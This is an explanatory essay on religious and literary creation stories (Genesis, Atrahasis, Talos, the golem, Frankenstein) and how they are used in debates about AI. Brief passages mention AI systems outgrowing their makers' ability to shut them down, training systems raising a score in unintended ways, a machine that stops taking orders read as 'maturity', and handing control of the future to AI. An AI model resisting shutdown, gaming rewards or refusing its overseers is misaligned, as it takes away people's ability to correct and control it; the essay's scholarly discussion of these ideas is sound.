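# Religious and creation stories about humans making intelligent beings, and their place in the debate over AI

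## How creation stories enter the discussion of AI

A creation story is a narrative that explains how a kind of being came to exist, including who made it, from what, for what purpose, and what the being and its maker owe each other. These obligations matter most in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Biology can explain where humans came from without mentioning obligations, but a creation story includes them in its account of the origin. For example, if gods made people to dig canals, then people ought to dig canals.

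In most of these stories, a god makes the first humans. In a smaller group, humans make a golem, a monster or a robot. All of these are made beings, meaning living or thinking things that come from craft, ritual or engineering instead of birth. The stories about human makers are hard to understand without the stories about gods, because they borrow so much from them.

AI has brought both groups into public debate. Engineers now build systems that converse, plan and work, and nobody has settled what people owe those systems, if anything, or what their arrival means for everyone else. People can find answers to both questions in the old stories. Sometimes a person cites a story openly, as when a theologian quotes Genesis, but often the reference is unstated, as in a stock photograph that alludes to one.

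### Three old patterns

The Bible opens with two accounts of the making of humans. In Genesis 1 God creates male and female in God's image and likeness and gives them rule over the animals and the earth. The biblical scholar Middleton (2015), in *Image of God*, warns that the Hebrew words alone cannot settle what "image" means. Theologians have read it in at least three ways. Middleton also points out that humans keep the image after they have sinned, and that in Genesis 9:6 it is the ground for forbidding murder. In Genesis 2 God shapes a man from dust like a potter, breathes life into him, puts him in a garden and forbids him only to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. In Genesis 3 the man and the woman eat from it. God sentences them to pain, toil and a return to dust, makes them clothes out of skins, and drives them from the garden. God's stated reason for expelling them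 is that the man "has become like one of us" and might next eat from the tree of life and live forever (USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 3*, the US Catholic bishops' annotated text).

In the Babylonian *Epic of Atrahasis*, from the seventeenth century BCE and translated on the ancient history website Livius (*The Epic of Atraḥasis*), a lower class of gods digs out the Tigris and the Euphrates for the great gods. After forty years, they burn their tools and surround the house of Enlil, the chief god, at night. The great gods concede that the work is too heavy and decide on a substitute, telling the birth goddess, "Let man assume the drudgery of the god." They slaughter one of their own, and she mixes his flesh and blood with clay to produce human beings. The humans multiply, their noise disturbs the gods, and Enlil sends a flood to wipe them out. The gods then go hungry because no farmers remain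 to bring sacrifices. They spare the survivor, Atrahasis, but take steps to limit the human population, including a demon that snatches babies from their mothers' laps.

Makers in Greek stories have more varied motives. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a poem some 2,700 years old, Zeus hides fire from men and the Titan Prometheus steals it back for them in a fennel stalk. In revenge, Zeus orders the smith god Hephaestus to mould a woman, Pandora, from earth and water, and Hermes gives her a deceitful nature. Pandora opens a jar and releases plagues among men, who had until then lived without sickness or hard toil. Prometheus makes humans himself only in later versions, such as Apollodorus's *The Library*, where he moulds men from water and earth. James George Frazer, who edited that text in 1921, noted that the earliest versions show Prometheus only as humanity's benefactor.

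Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete, comes nearest to a machine. He runs round the island three times a day and throws rocks at approaching ships. A single vein carries the fluid that keeps him alive, and in some versions a bronze stud closes it at the ankle. Theoi's *Talos*, a collection of translated ancient passages, contains conflicting accounts of his origin and death. Either Hephaestus forged him or he was the last of an old bronze race. The sorceress Medea drove him mad with drugs, or promised him immortality and pulled out the stud, or bewitched him so that he grazed his ankle on a rock.

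### Partner or servant

Gábor Ambrus, who writes on theology and science fiction, compares Genesis with the Mesopotamian myths and finds two very different meanings of "creature". In the Mesopotamian myths, humans have a god's blood but are still slaves. In one text, the god Enki and the goddess Ninmah get drunk at a feast celebrating the making of humanity and compete at shaping defective people. Ninmah makes seven people with various disabilities, and Enki finds a job for each. Ambrus concludes that people in these myths are the gods' playthings as well as their workers. The flood stories also differ. Enlil sends the flood because he wants to sleep, while the biblical God sends it because humans have become wicked, and saves Noah because Noah is just.

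On this reading, the creature in Genesis is a moral partner. God lets Adam name the animals, gives humans charge of the earth and leaves them free to make real decisions, including bad ones. Maker and creature are therefore responsible to each other, and the maker's responsibility grows with the creature's. Ambrus applies this to machines, arguing that people should think about humanlike robots in terms of partnership and responsibility, as in Genesis, rather than mastery.

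Ambrus probably makes the distinction too sharp. He holds that Adam works the garden for his own good, but a note in USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 2* describes the garden as a pleasure park for God, which the man tended for him. *Human Identity and Purpose Redefined*, a study of the same chapters, also says that God created humans to serve him, though as his children. Ambrus himself grants that the Bible calls Abraham and Moses servants, and that Job, whom God and Satan use to settle a dispute, looks rather like one of Enki's playthings.

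The stories still differ on whether the makers need humans. Enlil's gods starve without human farmers, while the God of Genesis does not need Adam. Companies build AI systems largely to get work done, so in this respect human makers are much closer to Enlil, which makes the biblical model awkward to apply to AI.

### Four roles for a maker

Partner and servant describe the creature. Seen from the maker's side, there are four roles worth telling apart: owner, parent, rival and ancestor.

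In some stories, an owner makes a being for use. The being owes work, and the owner owes it upkeep at most. *Atrahasis* is a clear example. The story of Talos is another, since Zeus gives Talos to his lover Europa much as someone might give a guard dog.

A parent makes a being in the parent's own likeness and at least partly for the being's own sake. The main obligation is then the maker's obligation to the being, and writers who take it seriously describe a creator's duty to care for the being, prepare it for the world and not abandon it. Victor Frankenstein is a famous example of a creator who fails in this duty. God does better in Genesis 3, where he clothes Adam and Eve before expelling them from Eden.

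A maker becomes a rival when the being might take something the maker wants to keep, as when Zeus keeps fire from men or God posts guards at the tree of life. But the same chapter of Genesis can also be read as a story about a parent. The USCCB notes give two scholarly accounts of the knowledge of good and evil. One is that it is a moral independence humans have no right to claim. The other is that it is adult experience, which inevitably ends a life of simple subordination. Adam's act is therefore either a revolt or part of growing up. Arguments about AI often divide in the same way. Two people can imagine a machine that stops taking orders, and one will call it revolt while the other calls it maturity, because one sees the maker as a rival and the other sees a parent.

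A maker in the role of ancestor creates a being that will outlast and replace it, and accepts this. The role is almost absent from the old stories, because the gods who create beings stay in charge afterwards. A god does die in *Atrahasis*, but he is used as material to make humans, and the gods who had him killed go on ruling. Hesiod comes closest, with gods who make a golden race of men, then a silver one, then a bronze one, but the races replace one another while the gods remain on Olympus. Only a mortal maker can be an ancestor in the full sense. Supporters of succession, the passing of control of the future from humans to AI, would like humanity to take up this role.

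One maker can play several of these roles, but Zeus fits none of them well in the story of Pandora. He makes her to hurt the men who already exist, not for her labour or company. A story can therefore settle everything between a maker and the being he makes, and still leave open what happens to the life that was already there.

### A robot hand in the Sistine Chapel

In April 2018 the European Commission published a plan for AI that included a group of 52 expert advisers. The group's web page had a picture of a human hand and a robot hand with their fingertips almost touching. The pose comes from Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, in which God reaches out to bring the first man to life. The picture appeared without any argument about creation, as similar pictures seem to on business sites.

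In *The AI Creation Meme* (2020), the anthropologist of religion Beth Singler collected 79 pictures of this type. She found 76 by searching Google Images for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence touching", and added the Commission's, one from the television series *Star Trek: Picard* and one from the website of the conspiracy theorist David Icke. Singler noted by hand what the pictures had in common. Most were blue. The human hands were all white and, except for one woman's, all male. Many designers had added a spark between the fingertips, which is not in Michelangelo's painting. Singler connects the spark with Luigi Galvani's electrical experiments on dead frogs and with *Frankenstein*.

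In the fresco, Adam is on the left and God is on the right. The machine's hand was on the left, in Adam's place, in 53 of the pictures (67%) and on the right, in God's place, in the other 26.

Which hand is the machine's matters a great deal, at least to anyone who takes the picture as a story. If the machine is Adam, humans come first and give it life, so it is in their debt. Someone who is proud of that and someone who thinks it is playing God, taking on a power that belongs to God or nature alone, could both see their view in the picture. If the machine is God, the human is waiting to receive something, and the machine has the authority. Singler doubts that designers intend this second version as doctrine and thinks they choose it for its looks, but allows that it might still affect viewers by making humans seem partly a product of their own technology.

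Singler also considers three readings from academic writing about what comes after the human. The transhumanist reading, in which people improve themselves with technology, fits badly because the hands stay separate and neither grows out of the other. The second reading, that the picture demotes humanity by giving Adam's place to another being, is odd because the human moves into God's place. The third, which looks ahead to artificial descendants, fits fairly well because the machine appears as a new creature at the start of its history. Reactions to the image can also depend on the viewer. In *Star Trek: Picard*, an ancient message includes the touching hands among its images, and the Romulans, an organic species, take it as a warning of apocalypse, while an android takes it as a promise of protection.

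These are one scholar's interpretations of the pictures. Singler did not test them on viewers, and it would take experiments to learn whether such images change anyone's opinion. The sample also can't show how common the motif is, because a search for "artificial intelligence touching" is likely to return it. The study's firmest finding is where the pictures appear. Sellers of stock images supplied 38 of the 79, and tracing those 38 led to at least hundreds of other sites. Others appeared at business publications such as *Forbes* and consultancies such as KPMG, which presumably wanted a generic picture of AI rather than a reference to a creation story.

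### Illustration and evidence

A rough way to test what a story contributes to an argument is to remove it and see whether the claim still has any support. A picture on a consultancy's website can't be tested this way because it contains no claim that anyone could check.

In Smithsonian magazine's *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of Crete*, the classicist Adrienne Mayor uses Talos both to illustrate a definition and to support a claim. Mayor describes a robot as something that can move on its own, interacts with its environment and has inner workings and a power source, and observes that Talos qualifies. The definition does not depend on Talos. Mayor also draws a lesson from Medea's trick, that however advanced a creation is, "there will always be some hacker" who finds its weakness. This lesson rests entirely on the myth. It may well be true, and people who break into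 computer systems for a living could supply evidence for it, but a weakness invented by a poet is not evidence. The historian Minsoo Kang, whom the same article cites, takes Talos for a living creature and does not accept that the Greeks thought of him as a machine. If Kang is right, Talos is no longer an example of a robot, and the lesson about hackers loses its only case.

Elon Musk also argued from stories in a 2014 speech that Singler quotes. He called work on AI "summoning the demon" and reminded the audience of the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it "doesn't work out." There are serious arguments that powerful AI could escape human control, but this isn't one of them, because storytellers prefer summonings that go wrong for the sake of a more interesting story.

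Sceptics of AI also draw on creation stories. Falk (2025), in *‘Artificial intelligence’ myths have existed for centuries*, suggests that investors may believe in AI because the myth of Prometheus is so deep in their imaginations. Falk is right to qualify this with "perhaps", since the essay offers no evidence from any investor. Falk then recalls Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century builder of clockwork figures who promised a complete artificial body and never produced one, and asks whether Silicon Valley will succeed where he failed. Unlike Prometheus, Vaucanson was a real person, but his failure reveals nothing about what a present-day AI system can do. The way to find that out is to test the system.

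Moral claims are harder to sort than forecasts. Ambrus makes a moral claim when he recommends Genesis over *Atrahasis*, and a story can serve as a thought experiment for that purpose. A reader who finds it monstrous that Enlil drowns people for being noisy has learned something about what makers may not do. But the lesson applies to AI only as far as the cases are alike, and a Babylonian poem cannot establish whether a particular machine can suffer.

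## The golem, from the Talmud to the computer

A golem is a humanlike creature that a learned Jew makes from earth and brings to life with Hebrew words. In the best-known story, the maker is Rabbi Judah Loew, who lived in Prague in the sixteenth century, and the golem is a clay servant that runs wild. People who compare AI to a golem usually have this story in mind, but for roughly a thousand years before it appeared, Jews told stories of artificial men who did no work and threatened nobody.

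### A man who could not answer

The oldest version of the golem story is a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and stories from late antiquity. Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) gives the passage, Sanhedrin 65b, in English. The rabbi Rava claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and cites a verse from Isaiah about sins separating people from God. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, who doesn't answer, and Zeira says, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" Two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, study a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve, and each time they create a calf and eat it.

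In the story, Rava gives no reason for making the man, and nobody objects to what he or Zeira did. The word "golem" doesn't appear either. It comes from Psalm 139:16, where it means something like an unformed embryo. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, traces its use for an artificial man to medieval mystics in the German-speaking lands.

Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, reads the passage as a joke about human fantasies of omnipotence. On this reading, the man's silence proves that he lacks the breath of life God gave Adam, and the calf is a second failure, because the rabbis wanted to make a human being and got only a calf to eat. The interpretation of the man's silence is plausible, but there is little in the text to suggest that the calf is a failure, since Hanina and Oshaya make one every week and seem content with it.

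Zeira has to talk to the man to find out what he is, so the man presumably looks normal. Later writers turned the man's silence into a doctrine. In a prayer-book commentary from 1560, translated on the Jewish text library Sefaria, Rabbi Naftali Zvi Herz wrote that people have the knowledge to make a new creature but that only God can give it speech.

### Letters and virgin soil

That knowledge came from the *Sefer Yetzirah*, or "Book of Creation", a short anonymous work in which God makes the world out of ten numbers and the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. The calf-makers in the Talmud study a book of this name, though Schäfer places the surviving work after them. In the translation in Sefaria's source collection *The Golem*, God engraves, weighs, swaps and combines the letters to form the soul of everything that exists or ever will. If letters are the parts the world is made of, then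 a person who knows the right combinations can repeat a little of God's work. Schäfer writes in *Golem Variations* that such a person could make a world, or just a golem.

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, groups of Jewish pietists in the Rhineland wrote instructions for making a golem, with long tables of letter combinations. The mystic was to shape a figure from soil that nobody had ever worked and recite the combinations over it in the correct order, and the figure would get up. If he recited them in reverse, it would sink back into the ground. An essay in Sapir (2023) describes a version in which the maker also walks forward to raise the creature and backward to destroy it, and compares a failed recitation to a program that doesn't run. The comparison is fair, since the writers of these recipes warned that even small errors could have grave consequences, according to the Jewish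 Museum Berlin.

Gershom Scholem, the twentieth-century historian who made Jewish mysticism an academic subject, called this golem's purpose "purely psychic" (quoted in *Brave New Golems*, Jewish Review of Books). The mystic gave the figure no work to do. He made it so that he could contemplate God's power to create, and then dissolved it at once. The Jewish Virtual Library's encyclopedia entry also connects the detailed instructions with ecstatic experience. Schäfer puts more weight on display, arguing that the pietists believed they had the perfect righteousness that Rava's contemporaries lacked, and that a golem would prove it. Idel, in *Golem*, the standard scholarly history, argues that the idea gave the Jewish elite a special status, because only they knew Hebrew deeply enough to have such powers. These explanations are compatible, since a ritual can overwhelm the person who performs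 it and also impress the people who hear about it afterwards.

The medieval maker is more like an art student who copies a master's painting to learn how the master worked than an owner, parent, rival or ancestor. He wants nothing from the golem. What he might owe it barely comes up, because the golem is gone within minutes.

### The servant that outgrew its maker

Stories about useful golems, and then dangerous ones, came much later. Rubin (2013), in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, finds that storytellers began to credit specific rabbis with making golems only in the early modern period, when stories about trouble controlling golems were still very rare.

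Gelbin finds the model for the modern story in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, printed in 1674. According to Arnold, Polish Jews make clay men to do their housework. An amulet with the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", keeps the golem alive. It starts small and grows a little every day until it is stronger than the people who made it. They then remove the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead", and it collapses. But a rabbi called Elias, probably the sixteenth-century Elijah of Chelm, waited too long, and his golem grew so tall that he could no longer reach the word. He told it to take off its boots so that it would bend down. When it did, he removed the letter, and the clay fell on him and crushed him. In the eighteenth century Rabbi Jacob Emden, a descendant of Elijah, told a milder version in which the golem only injures the rabbi.

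Arnold's golem never rebels. It does its chores and follows its last order exactly. The danger is that it keeps growing, and its maker can stop it only while he can still reach the switch. This is closer than a story of a rampage to the worry that people will lose the ability to shut down AI systems as the systems become more capable.

Scholars disagree about the story's origins. Gelbin doubts the usual view that it grew out of old Yiddish folklore, and thinks it came at least partly from Christian writers, some of them hostile to Jews. In the early 1600s Samuel Brenz, a convert from Judaism, accused Jews of making golems by sorcery. Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, a Jewish writer, replied in 1615 that Jews had lost the ability after Talmudic times, and that the golems in his part of the world were born to mothers, using the word in its other sense of "fool". In 1812 the German novelist Achim von Arnim,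 who banned Jews and converts from Judaism from his dining club, gave a female golem the greed and deceit he attributed to her Jewish maker.

The University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* describes research by the folklorists Edan Dekel and Gantt Gurley, who treat the tale as a Jewish legend from the region of Poland that dates to at least the seventeenth century. Both accounts could be partly right. Elijah's descendants said that he had made a man, but that doesn't establish who added the growth and the falling clay to the story.

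### How late Prague came

Loew died in 1609, and many popular accounts date his golem to his lifetime. In *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, the historian Shnayer Leiman examined the evidence after a rabbinic journal printed ten "proofs" that Loew made a golem. He reports that one proof was a phrase from Loew's epitaph, "it is not possible to relate", but the full line is about Loew's good deeds, which were too great to describe. Another was a twentieth-century forgery of a letter from Loew explaining the golem.

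Leiman counters these proofs by pointing out that for two centuries writers did not mention the story. Loew wrote a great deal and never mentioned a golem, and neither did his contemporaries or a biography from 1745. Silence is often weak evidence, but some of these writers had good reason to bring the subject up. In a sermon in 1780 Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a scholar born in Prague, listed famous golem-makers. He named Elijah of Chelm and Avigdor Kara, a rabbi of Prague who died in 1439, but not Loew. Four years later Saul Berlin mentioned a legend in which Loew makes a castle come down from the sky, but used a different rabbi's golem as his example of one. Those choices are very hard to explain if people already knew the Prague story. Leiman suggests that the golem story may have passed from Kara, whom most people had forgotten by then, to the more famous Loew.

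*The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) identifies the earliest known version of the story in an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn. Leiman had earlier cited a printed account from 1836. Jewish Action's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* ("Maharal" is Loew's traditional title) argues that people told the story aloud before anyone printed it. That is likely, but it probably makes the story only decades older, not centuries.

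In the 1840s the Bohemian physician Leopold Weisel wrote the version of the story that became standard. In the usual telling, Loew puts a slip of paper with God's name on it into the golem, which chops wood and carries water. He takes the slip out before every Sabbath. One week he forgets, the golem goes into a frenzy, and Loew has to get the paper back. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, popularised a heroic golem that protects Jews from the false charge that they murdered Christians for their blood. He passed his book off as an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law, though it includes an invented cardinal of Prague.

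Goethe published his poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, in 1797, almost forty years before the first known story of a Prague golem. This undermines the common claim, made by Schäfer among others, that the poem descends directly from a Prague episode in which Loew's wife puts the golem to housework. Goethe might have known the older story about Elijah, but Gelbin thinks the poem's influence on later golem stories is clearer.

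### Can a golem make up the ten?

Jewish law requires ten men for certain prayers. Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, was descended from Elijah of Chelm, so he had a family interest in whether an artificial man could be one of them. He took up the question in a responsum, a rabbi's written answer on a point of law. (The Sapir essay credits him with the story of the growing golem, but this responsum has nothing about growth.)

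Ashkenazi, in *Chakham Tzvi 93*, begins with an argument on each side. In Leviticus 22:32, God is to be sanctified "within the children of Israel", which seems to rule out a creature that is nobody's child. But the Talmud teaches that someone who brings up an orphan counts as the parent, based on a verse that calls five children Michal's, though her sister Merav gave birth to them. Perhaps making a creature also makes someone its parent. A golem would then be the offspring of the righteous man who made it, and so an Israelite.

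He settles the matter by way of Rabbi Zeira, in four steps.

1. Zeira destroyed Rava's man.
2. This was not murder. Genesis 9:6 forbids shedding "the blood of a human", and the next words, usually translated "by a human", can also mean "within a human". On that reading the verse protects only a human who formed inside another human, in a womb.
3. Even so, Zeira should not have destroyed something useful, and a tenth man for prayers would be useful.
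4. Zeira did destroy him, so the man could not have served as a tenth. A golem doesn't count.

The argument works only if Zeira knew the law and had considered the point. A rabbi has good reason to treat a Talmudic sage's conduct as evidence of the law, but an outsider has much less reason to do so.

Ashkenazi never mentions that Rava's man couldn't speak, though he could easily have argued that a mute creature has no mind and therefore can't pray. His test for murder depends only on where a being came from, not on what it can do. A machine that talked brilliantly would fail the test, just as a lump of clay would. If taken literally, the test would also exclude a baby from an artificial womb, yet hardly anyone would deny that killing such a baby is murder. Ashkenazi notes that there are other interpretations of the verse, and it seems unwise to build a general theory of who matters on this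 one.

He does give the golem one small protection, that nobody should destroy it while it is useful, but people owe about the same to any useful tool.

### Golem Aleph

The Weizmann Institute in Rehovot built Israel's first computer, the WEIZAC, which filled a space the size of an auditorium and ran its first calculations in 1955. When a successor was ready in 1963, Scholem wrote to Chaim Pekeris, who had led the original project, to suggest calling it Golem Aleph, or "Golem One". Pekeris agreed, on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot* goes through the speech Scholem gave there on 17 June 1965.

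Scholem knew that the medieval golem had no practical use. He instead compared the computer with the golem of Prague, a servant he called "Rabbi Loew's robot". Combinations of 22 letters had brought the golem to life, while the computer needed only two symbols, zero and one, a simplification Scholem thought the old kabbalists, the Jewish mystics, would have welcomed. The computer ran on electricity instead of God's name. It lacked the golem's human shape and wasn't much to look at, though Scholem hoped to learn in due time what "spiritual beauties" it had inside. Computers would shrink, whereas the golem of Prague had grown. He doubted that the golem could correct its mistakes, but the computer seemed able to learn and improve to some extent.

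He closed by complaining that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, and by telling the golem and its creator, "Develop peacefully and don't destroy the world."

Most of this is a good joke. The point about power is loose, because every machine needs power. The point about symbols is the closest parallel, but for the kabbalists, letters had power because God had made the world out of them. Engineers chose zero and one because they were convenient, and a computer can run on other notations. The remark about learning has lasted best, since learning is what made later AI systems work.

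Gelbin sees a serious purpose behind the jokes. Fifty years earlier, Scholem had written a poem lamenting how Gustav Meyrink's bestselling novel *The Golem* portrayed the figure. In Gelbin's reading, naming an Israeli engineering achievement after the golem was a way to reclaim the figure.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

A year before the speech, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, had published a short book called *God and Golem, Inc.* Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener took the Prague legend for history and wrote that Loew had persuaded Emperor Rudolf that he could bring clay to life. Otherwise, the golem appears mainly at the end of the book, where Wiener calls the machine its modern counterpart. His best-known argument draws on other stories and on how game-playing machines work.

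Wiener describes checkers and chess programs that score each legal move by combining things that usually help a player, such as keeping pieces, staying mobile and controlling squares. The program then plays the move with the highest score. A program that learns also adjusts its method as it goes, to win more often. Anything the designers left out of the score has no effect on which move the program chooses, however much they care about it.

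Wiener found the same problem in tales of magic. He retells *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and then W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which an English couple get a dried paw that grants wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the son has died in an accident, and offers them £200. Magic, Wiener wrote, gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. He had in mind the real possibility that the United States or the Soviet Union would let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

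Wiener argued that people can correct a machine only if they can see it going wrong in time. People normally get what they want by checking their progress and turning back when they have to, which they can't do with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab before it hit a tree. Failsafe devices help with dangers that engineers already understand but do very little about unforeseen ones. So he wanted human judgment involved from an early stage. A translation machine, for instance, could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose.

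The previous section suggested removing a story from an argument to see whether the claim still stands. Wiener's claim does, because the checkers program is enough to support it. The monkey's paw is also a little misleading. In Jacobs's story, a holy man enchanted the paw to show that defying fate is foolish, so it was always going to hurt its owners. Wiener's machine has no such purpose, and could do harm because it doesn't account for something its designers left out.

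He was also interested in the kind of person who wants a golem, whom he called a "gadget worshiper." Such a person would like to blame machines for dangerous decisions, and loves them because they never talk back, which makes a servant that can't speak ideal.

### A golem that talks

Wiener's problem is now central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Arbesman, in an online newsletter, presents the monkey's paw passage as an early discussion of it. But the comparison only partly fits today's systems. A chatbot usually guesses what its user means, and it can refuse a request, which Arnold's golem never does. Taking instructions literally is more of a problem in training, where developers reward a system for a high score and it may learn to raise the score in ways they never wanted.

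The comparison works better for the idea that words bring the golem to life. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, and users direct them by writing to them. The wording can matter a good deal, but a chatbot will probably still answer a request with half its words misspelled, whereas one wrong letter might have ruined a medieval mystic's ritual.

The comparison fails on speech, because Zeira exposed Rava's man when he didn't answer, and a modern chatbot would have answered. A Talmud column in The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that the man stayed silent because Rava had not given him a large language model. If speech means producing sensible replies, then Herz was wrong in 1560, because people can give it to the things they make. A defender could answer that Herz mentioned speech together with intelligence, and meant speech with understanding. That may be right, but then Zeira's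 test no longer works, because a reply alone doesn't prove that the speaker understands. Anyone who denies that a chatbot is a person needs a reason other than a failure to reply.

Ashkenazi's responsum offers one, which may be why Jewish writers on AI so often turn to it. Rosenfeld (1966) was already writing about machines in *Religion and the Robot*, published in the Orthodox journal *Tradition* a year after Scholem's speech. Halpern, in *Of Monsters and Minyans*, quotes a claim that the responsum became "required reading" for ethicists and policy-makers considering cloning and human embryos as well as AI. Baroff, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?*, starts from Scholem's choice of name.

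The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), also carried by Jewish Vues, complains that Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the legal status of a golem. The article concedes that the analogy can seem strained, since a golem is a physical thing made by mystical means and AI is code, but still argues that it points to something deeper. The complaint is fair, because whether a machine can be the tenth man at prayers matters much less than what it might do to people's work or safety. Ashkenazi's answer to the prayer question would be no in any case, and Halpern accepts that answer.

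## Frankenstein and R.U.R.

Rava's man couldn't answer when a rabbi spoke to him, but the made being in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) talks for six chapters, largely about how badly its maker has treated it. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", introduced the word "robot". People who write about AI often cite both works, usually as warnings that machines will turn on us. Both works tell that story, but in each of them much has gone wrong before the violence starts.

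### Two readings of Frankenstein

Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, discovers how to bring dead matter to life. He builds a body about eight feet tall, because working with small parts would slow him down, and looks forward to the gratitude of a new species. When the creature opens its eyes, he finds it hideous and runs away. It hides near a cottage, learns to speak and read by watching the family inside, and tries to befriend them, but they drive it off. It later kills Victor's little brother and asks Victor for a female companion. Victor starts to make one, then tears her apart. The creature then kills Victor's closest friend and his bride, and Victor dies in the Arctic while hunting it.

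On one reading, Victor's sin is making life at all. He tells Walton, the explorer who writes down his story, that a man is happier if he doesn't try to become greater than his nature allows. In Shelley's 1818 text, he also blames his "curiosity and lawless devices" when a court tries an innocent servant, Justine, for his brother's murder. The subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, seems to support this reading, but it is weak evidence. Hesiod's Prometheus, unlike Victor, did not abandon anyone, according to a note in an annotated online edition of *Frankenstein*.

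Shelley made this reading easier when she revised the book in 1831. In her new introduction, she wrote that it would be frightful for a human to mock the Creator's work. The literary scholar Oancea (2025), in *Frankenstein or Pygmalion*, supports a similar view with Victor's remark about the barriers that keep people out of "the citadel of nature", but Shelley added that line in 1831 too.

On the other reading, which the creature shares, Victor's sin is abandoning what he made. The creature has read *Paradise Lost*, Milton's epic about the fall of humanity, and takes it for true history. Milton's God looked after Adam and gave him Eve, while the creature has had nobody. It tells Victor, "I ought to be thy Adam", but says it is more like the fallen angel, except that it had done nothing wrong when Victor drove it away. Shelley also put three lines of the poem on her title page, in which Adam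 asks whether he ever requested to be made. Later in the same speech, Adam imagines a disobedient son of his own making the same excuse, and admits that he wouldn't accept it. The creature has a better case than Adam, because its maker gave it nothing after the first night.

The plot mostly supports the creature. No god punishes Victor, and the creature starts out kind. It gathers firewood for the family in the cottage, and when it saves a girl from drowning, a man shoots it. The family's blind father speaks to it gently until the others come home. Victor comes to feel "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were", and on his deathbed he still says he was bound to make it happy if he could. He also warns Walton against ambition, but then adds that someone else may succeed where he failed, which suggests he didn't think the deed itself was forbidden.

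This reading has two problems. The creature is arguing its own case, and neglect doesn't excuse it for strangling a child and letting Justine hang. Also, almost everyone who can see the creature recoils, so even a devoted Victor could not have given it an ordinary life. But Victor is partly to blame for that reaction, because he made the creature gigantic to save time. His failure of care seems to begin with the design, well before he abandons the creature.

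Victor Frankenstein's more respectable reason for destroying the companion is his fear that the pair will have children whose descendants will threaten the human race. When he is dying, he says that his duty to other people outweighed his duty to the creature because more happiness and misery depended on it. Shelley never shows that he is wrong. A creator can have a real duty to his creation that is outweighed by his duty to the people who already existed.

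### The statue that somebody wanted

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Roman poem from about 8 CE, the sculptor Pygmalion carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with her. He prays to Venus for a wife like the statue, not daring to ask for the statue itself. When he next kisses it, the ivory softens under his hands like wax. He keeps touching the woman to make sure she is alive, and they later marry and have a child. Victor Frankenstein, by contrast, flees from his creature as soon as he sees it come to life.

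Oancea explains the difference largely by permission. Venus gives the statue life, so Pygmalion never takes on a power that humans aren't supposed to have, while Victor works alone. Oancea also suggests that the creature seems monstrous more because it is man-made than because of any trait it has. The novel gives little support for that, since the villagers who throw stones at the creature can see only what it looks like and don't know where it came from.

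A simpler explanation is that Pygmalion wanted the being he made, while Victor wanted the achievement of making one. But Pygmalion is not a good model of a creator's duty either. He loves the statue, but he carved her to suit himself because real women disgust him. Ovid gives her no name (later writers called her Galatea) and no lines, and nobody asks whether she wants to marry Pygmalion, the first man she sees.

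### The Frankenstein complex

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which people build a robot and the robot destroys them. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he granted that knowledge has its dangers but argued that people should not retreat from it. He reasoned that a robot would be a manufactured product like any other, and that engineers would build in safeguards, just as knives have handles and stairs have banisters. In his fiction the safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, it must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

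This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a made being must rebel because makers in stories always get punished. It is less reassuring about actual AI, because developers can't write a law into a model and know it will hold. They train the model and then test whether it behaves as intended, which it sometimes doesn't.

Asimov's laws also don't address the creature's complaint. The creature offers to be "mild and docile" if Victor does his part, while Asimov's robots are docile without getting anything in return. The laws protect people from robots the way a handle protects a person from a knife. That is enough for a knife, but if a robot can suffer, there is also the question of what its maker owes it.

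### What a maker would owe

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, begin with the creature's speech and go on to defend something like its conclusion. They are concerned with "human-grade" AI, which would reason roughly as people do and could also feel joy and suffering. Their case goes like this:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them that explains why.
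2. There could be AIs that don't differ from humans in any relevant respect.
3. So those AIs would deserve about as much consideration as humans.
4. Anyone who deliberately makes such an AI, and chooses what it will be like, becomes responsible for its welfare.
5. People don't normally have that responsibility for strangers, so the maker would owe the AI more than a human stranger.

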